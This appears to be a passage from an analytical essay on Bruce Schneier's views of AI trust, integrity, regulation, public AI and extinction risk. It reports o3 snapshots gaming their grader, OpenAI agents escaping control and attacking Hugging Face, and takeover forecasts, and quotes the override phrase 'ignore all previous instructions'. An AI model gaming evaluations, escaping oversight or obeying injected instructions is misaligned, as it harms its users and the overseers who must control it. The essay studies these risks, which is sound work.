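Users can't easily check this from experience. If an assistant always books decent flights with the airline that pays its maker, it will seem reliable. To detect the favoritism, users would have to know how the company trained the assistant and what it told the assistant to prefer, and they depend on someone with access to tell them.

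A model with steady aims is harder to fit into Schneier's two categories of trust. The later snapshots of o3, for instance, tended toward whatever they believed their grader wanted. Knowing such a model's aims helps predict its behavior, but Schneier associates knowledge of intentions with interpersonal trust, and he says that AIs have no agency. He does ask for AI whose values and goals people understand, so his remedy covers such models even though his categories do not. He doesn't discuss whether good aims could be a reason to trust a model.

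### Integrity

The largest addition in 2025 is a discussion of integrity. Security engineers traditionally try to protect three properties of a system: confidentiality, which keeps data secret; integrity, which keeps it correct; and availability, which keeps the system running. Schneier uses integrity broadly, to mean that data must be accurate from collection to deletion and that the processing must be sound. For example, an undo button protects integrity, and stickers that make a self-driving car misread a road sign are an attack on it.

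Schneier ranks integrity above confidentiality for AI because an attacker would gain more by changing an AI's advice than by reading it, for example in a trade negotiation. The AI's owner may never notice the change, and even a capable adviser is useless if it might have been altered. He predicts that integrity will be the main security problem of the next decade.

The most common attack of this kind is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI model reads. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore all previous instructions and hand over the cash. A human worker would refuse, but language models often comply with similar instructions. Prompt injection can therefore make an assistant secretly work against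 its user, even if the company that made it is honest.

Integrity would not make an assistant loyal, however. A chatbot built by its maker to favor the highest bidder could pass every test for tampering. Schneier treats disloyal companies and outside attackers as separate sources of failure. He wants laws to deal with the companies, and both laws and research to deal with the attackers. In June 2026 he wrote that there are no technical means of verifying the integrity of an AI system.

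### Rules for the companies

Schneier wants laws that make companies disclose when they use AI, how they trained it and what biases it has. He also wants safety rules, minimum security standards and penalties large enough to matter. The 2023 version adds a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in a client's best interest. Doctors, lawyers and accountants have this duty because they cannot do their work without private information, and Schneier argues that an AI assistant will need even more private information than they do.

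This remedy best fits his diagnosis. It would make a company liable for selling its chatbot's recommendations, just as a lawyer would be liable for secretly taking money to steer a client's decision. Yet the 2025 version omits the passage without explanation. It still says that AI should work in the user's interest, but it no longer proposes a specific duty that a user could enforce.

In both versions, Schneier insists that the law should bind people and companies, not AIs, and he accuses the European Union and others of getting this wrong. As stated, this is unfair to the EU's AI Act, which puts its obligations on companies. Schneier and Sanders make the point more precisely in *How to build AI for democracy*, an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). They say regulators pay too much attention to technical details, such as a model's size, and too little to the choices of the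 organizations behind the model.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defense that users can check the answers for themselves. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), Schneier and Sanders welcomed the ruling. The court took roughly the approach they want, treating the summaries as Google's own statements rather than those of an independent speaker.

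Regulating the company is a less complete answer when a model does something its maker tried to prevent. OpenAI, for example, did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. Schneier says that a human is always responsible, whether or not the AI caused the harm, though he allows that this may not be true forever. That principle determines who pays for the harm, and liability would give companies a reason to keep their filters on and their test systems isolated. But liability would not give them a method of control that nobody has yet. A month before the Hugging Face attack, Schneier himself wrote that there is no way to stop models from causing incidental harm during harmless tasks. Makers have even less control over models that anyone can download, so rules for those models would have to apply to the users. *Rewiring Democracy* proposes rules for some users, including police, attorneys and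 political campaigns.

### Public AI

Schneier's last remedy is public AI, by which he means models that universities, nonprofit groups or governments build for everyone's use. A corporate model doesn't count even if it is free to use or a government licenses it, and an open-source model counts only if its makers answer to the public. He wants public models to compete with corporate ones, not replace them.

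His standard example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions trained on properly licensed data, using public supercomputers. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) says it is a year or two behind the main corporate models but good enough for most purposes. It is probably good enough for summarizing a document, but it is not good enough for finding software flaws, where a few months' lead matters.

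Schneier made the case again after a dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and three days later the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreigners from using it. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it blocked access for everyone. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the company had to withdraw its two most advanced models and restored them on July 1.

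In *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves* (2026), Schneier argued that the order would not help, because other companies were only months behind and open-source models were less than a year behind. He wrote that an AI system can be fast, smart or secure, but only two of these at once, and that companies make this trade-off in secret. He concluded that a public option was now urgent, and called for public funding for open-source models and harnesses.

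The conclusion only partly follows. A public developer could show people what it had given up for safety, which would put pressure on companies to do the same. But this would not stop anyone from misusing a more capable model from somewhere else, which is the danger Schneier describes in most of the essay. The open-source models he asks for would also not necessarily be public by his own definition.

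The same month, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, compared public AI with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government take half the stock of the big AI companies. They objected that a government with such a stake would want the companies to make money, and cited Norway, where dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. They preferred to tax the companies and build public models separately. By August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) had gone further, proposing in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories if they failed financially.

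### Trusting the government that runs it

Several readers of the August essay objected that they did not trust the government that would take over. One of them, Clive Robinson, predicted that the current administration would use the laboratories for authoritarian control. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes a similar argument in *The government has no business in AI*. He points to the influence President Trump gained across the government in the first year of his second term, and says a government-run AI would be no different.

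The August essay promises democratic oversight but does not answer this objection. Schneier and Sanders answer it in *Rewiring Democracy*. They grant that readers may distrust their own government, and that a state could build a public model to oppress its citizens. They reply that citizens have more say over a democracy than customers have over a corporation, especially when the corporation has little competition, and that voters can remove a corrupt government.

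That reply is fair for issues such as privacy rules or prices, but weaker for politics. Schneier worries that a chatbot might slant its account of a political issue toward a party that paid its maker. The party in power would control a government model, and voters might consult it about the same election that is supposed to hold it accountable. He and Sanders also have recent reason for doubt. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), they complained about a lack of transparency in the government's 3,611 current or planned uses of AI.

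Schneier's definition supports a better reply, though he doesn't use it this way. He says individuals should be able to run public models themselves. A copy on someone's own computer does not send their data to the government, and the government can't alter it after an election. Running a copy would not remove a bias from training, but outsiders could look for one if the developer published the training data and methods. People could also choose among models from several public bodies. An American who distrusts Washington can already use the Swiss model Apertus, which is free for anyone to use.

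Public AI models still need funding, and Schneier is not optimistic that they will get it in the United States. In his November post, he lists public AI alongside company liability, antitrust action and taxes, then says that very little will happen "as long as money controls politics."

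## Why he signed the extinction statement and doubts extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", together with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Schneier signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

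Two days later, Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction. The headlines about extinction had surprised him. He had read the statement as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he does think that AI, like them, is "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over." That spring he had told the RSA Conference that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of governance, and he signed with that talk in mind. He considered spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar." He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

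The wording partly allows his reading. The statement gives no probability, and most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors, so a reader could take the comparison as the main point. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could have signed in good conscience. But the signatories asked the world to mitigate a risk of extinction, which would make no sense if there were no such risk. The organizers also made clear that they meant extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has "Risk of Extinction" in its headline, and in it the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, warns that future AIs could threaten human existence. Schneier doesn't say whether he had seen the release when he signed.

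### Class breaks

Schneier does think AI could cause a catastrophe. In the same post he says people should worry because AI and robots affect the physical world directly and are vulnerable to "class breaks", attacks that use one flaw to defeat every copy of a system. For example, someone who finds a flaw in the software of a popular electronic lock can open every lock of that model, while a burglar who picks a lock gets into only one house. A similar flaw in software that drives cars could let an attacker cause thousands of crashes at once.

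This makes sense of his comparison with pandemics, since a new virus also spreads through a population that shares a weakness. The risk requires only an attacker or an accident, not an AI with its own aims.

The idea also applies to an AI's own behavior, though Schneier doesn't spell this out in the post. Copies of a model are identical, so if training leaves the model with a harmful aim, every copy has it. Schneier says the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face came from two OpenAI models.

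### Risks that already exist

Schneier's first reason for doubting extinction comes from his book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018), which he quotes in the post. In it, he describes AI and robots as the culmination of older technologies, such as machine learning, automation and autonomy, whose risks are already here. Most of his worries about driverless cars already apply to internet-connected cars with drivers, and most of his worries about robot soldiers already apply to autonomous weapons. In 2021 he still thought practical applications of research on general AI, meaning AI that can handle any kind of task, were probably decades away.

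The comparison works for dangers that come from connecting software to machinery, because a hijacked car is about as dangerous with a driver as without one. It works less well for dangers that come from intelligence. A connected car cannot outwit its owner, so we can learn little from it about a system that can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, predicts in *The Problem* (2024) that there will be an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

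Schneier has since moved some way toward this objection. In his 2026 keynote, he called AI's hacking of social, economic and political systems "a difference in kind, not just degree." If so, the older technologies don't already carry that risk.

### Will lesser dangers leave time?

His second reason comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that hostile, superintelligent machines will not appear suddenly, because less intelligent and less belligerent ones will come long before them, and "the really grumpy machines" before those. Schneier concludes that people will see any new security risks coming long before they arrive. This is reassuring only if people also recognize the early cases as warnings, have enough time left, and are able to act.

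The incidents of 2026 fit the order Brooks predicted. AI agents broke into real systems during tests and did limited harm, and the break-ins became widely known. AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) reported that some people saw the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot".

Schneier regards the attack as genie behavior, but his own examples of that behavior include the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that consumes all the Earth's resources because its goal is to make paper clips. It is a standard illustration of how an AI without malice could kill everyone. If the comparison is apt, the two cases differ mainly in how much power the AI has.

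How much time remains therefore depends on how quickly AI systems gain power. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was accelerating. Acceleration shortens the warning period Brooks counts on. For example, if progress doubled in speed, a four-year step from a grumpy machine to a dangerous one would take two years.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, opened a lecture series in Toronto that November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that even a US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon afterward.

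Christiano also puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. He evidently thinks such a system could exist without taking over.

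These are one expert's judgments, and a takeover need not mean extinction. They still count against Brooks's argument, because Brooks says there will be time. Someone who gives Christiano's timing even a modest chance of being right can't rely on that.

Time also helps only if people can act, and Schneier has become more pessimistic about that than his argument allows. In June 2026 he wrote on Schneier on Security that rising AI capability is a "species-level problem" and that the world has no mechanism for the global cooperation it requires. In July he dismissed all attempts at control, including a pause in AI research, as futile and urged governments to concentrate on defense. If he is right, people could see the danger coming, as Brooks expects, and still be unable to change course.

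### Doomsayers, reformers and warriors

Schneier used Brooks's argument again in September 2023 in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a New York Times essay written with Nathan Sanders. The essay divides the people arguing about AI into three camps. The "doomsayers" fear that AI will wipe out humanity. The "reformers" want to deal with harms already happening, such as racist policing and hiring software that marks down women's résumés. The "warriors" talk about national security and competition with China, some out of real concern and others for money.

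Schneier and Sanders side with the reformers, whose concerns they call "well documented and urgent". They criticize the doomsayers most harshly, and name Hinton and Bengio among them. They say the doomsayers' vision of a godlike AI "sounds like science fiction", but grant that these people are serious.

The essay doesn't mention that Schneier had signed the same statement as Hinton and Bengio four months earlier. It even lists the idea that AI could "pose a risk on par with nukes" among the doomsayers' beliefs, though that was close to his own position in June. He had already explained publicly, however, that he didn't share the fear of extinction. The signatories were also a mixed group that included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom the essay puts among the warriors.

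### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In the essay, Schneier and Sanders warn against letting nightmare scenarios "strategically distract from more immediate concerns." This is Schneier's third reason for resisting talk of extinction. He had made a related point in his June post, where he agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that runaway AI was probably some way off and that more urgent risks deserved more weight. Their argument about priorities depends on how far off runaway AI is, whereas the claim about distraction can be tested directly.

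Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They presented AI's risks in different ways and measured how concerned people were afterward. Participants worried more about present threats, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about extinction, and dramatic warnings did not reduce that worry. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones.

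The survey is good evidence against the claim that frightening the public about extinction makes people care less about bias or jobs. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because it doesn't measure how legislatures spend their time or which research foundations fund. Schneier and Sanders were concerned about lawmakers as well as the public.

A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, uses the study to argue that people should generally presume that claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are false. Senator Bernie Sanders fits this view. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he raises AI's effects on the economy, warfare and children alongside the fear that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet.

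A better argument for concentrating on present harms comes from research on public messaging. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. It also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who do fear extinction might therefore do better to talk about jobs, though this has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

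Schneier and Sanders write that a society as large as ours can deal with several problems at once. They mean that people who fear extinction should also oppose present harms. By the same reasoning, people who oppose present harms could also prepare for worse ones.

### Is fear of AI really fear of corporations?

Schneier's fourth reason is that fears about AI are largely fears about corporate power. He takes this from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said in 2021 that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. In the New York Times essay, Schneier and Sanders apply this to the fear of extinction, and call the paperclip maximizer a caricature of every start-up's business plan.

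Schneier and Sanders (2026) returned to Chiang in August 2026 in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, which imagines an AI assistant for doctors. The assistant could give each doctor more time with patients, or managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens. Schneier and Sanders conclude that society should steer AI toward public benefit instead of slowing it down. In *Bruce Schneier*, Bouček (2026) asked Schneier which single rule for AI he would impose worldwide, and he said he would break up the tech monopolies.

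One reader of the August essay, commenting as "surprised", objected that AI that makes hacking easy, and may soon help people make biological weapons, is dangerous whoever owns it. Free models, which Schneier and Sanders discuss with some approval, give everyone those abilities. Breaking up the monopolies would not change this, and might create more companies racing to build the same thing.

Schneier had made a similar point two months earlier in his June essay on Anthropic's Fable, writing that the problem was "the general trend of increasing AI capabilities", whichever model was ahead at the time. The two positions are compatible if profit drives the trend. But a public laboratory could also build a system it couldn't control, so changing who owns AI would not be enough.

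Corporate power can also be a reason to take the risk of extinction more seriously. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why society lets ruthless private companies shape the human future when their products risk catastrophe. A company under pressure to beat its rivals is more likely to release something dangerous, so anyone who distrusts these companies as much as Schneier does has more reason to worry about what they build.

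Chiang's remark explains why people are afraid but doesn't show whether they are right to be. The New York Times essay has the same weakness when it discusses the doomsayers' motives. Schneier and Sanders write that Hinton and Bengio seem "deeply invested" in the idea that their inventions have no limits. They link the doomsayers to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future, and to wealthy supporters such as the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They also quote the historian David C. Brock, who calls such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

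Motives matter when people ask others to trust their judgment, or propose rules that would benefit them. Schneier and Sanders make a fair point that big AI companies could benefit from regulation, since they can afford to comply with rules that would cripple a start-up. But an argument isn't wrong because of the motives of the people making it. The essay's only real answer to the claim that AI could kill everyone is the one from Brooks.

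Some people who give these warnings also have no obvious commercial motive. In a blurb on *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Huw Price notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not come from the AI industry and wrote about the risks before it existed in its present form. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, but he wants the leading laboratories to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, even though a pause would be costly for OpenAI.

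### The book endorsement and after

Schneier endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI will kill everyone if anyone builds it on the present path. In his blurb, which appears in MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he calls it "a sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI". He adds that both skeptics and believers need to understand its arguments and work for an AI future that does more good than harm.

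In his endorsement, Schneier accepts that the risks are real and that the argument deserves a hearing, a marked change from his 2023 talk of "bombastic nightmare visions". He doesn't say that AI will or could cause extinction, or whether he is one of the skeptics or believers. Other endorsers were more explicit. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, wrote that he doubted AI was on course to cause extinction but that this might be a failure of his imagination. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on arms control, found the case for human annihilation compelling.

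A long-time reader of Schneier's blog wrote on LessWrong that the endorsement was quite a surprise and that they would have described him as scornful of worries about extinction. The reader who objected to the August 2026 essay was also confused that Schneier had praised the book.

By then the public argument about extinction had become much louder. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which is closer to Schneier's view.

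Schneier does not seem to have joined that argument. In the lists of his essays on Schneier on Security, no title or summary from January to late November 2026 deals with extinction or superintelligence. One from March mentions "existential risks" in passing, and one from July calls the concentration of wealth and power "society's greatest risk". His remark about a "species-level problem" concerned the lack of a global body to govern AI. None of this shows that he has changed his mind about extinction, and his June 2023 post is still his clearest statement on it.
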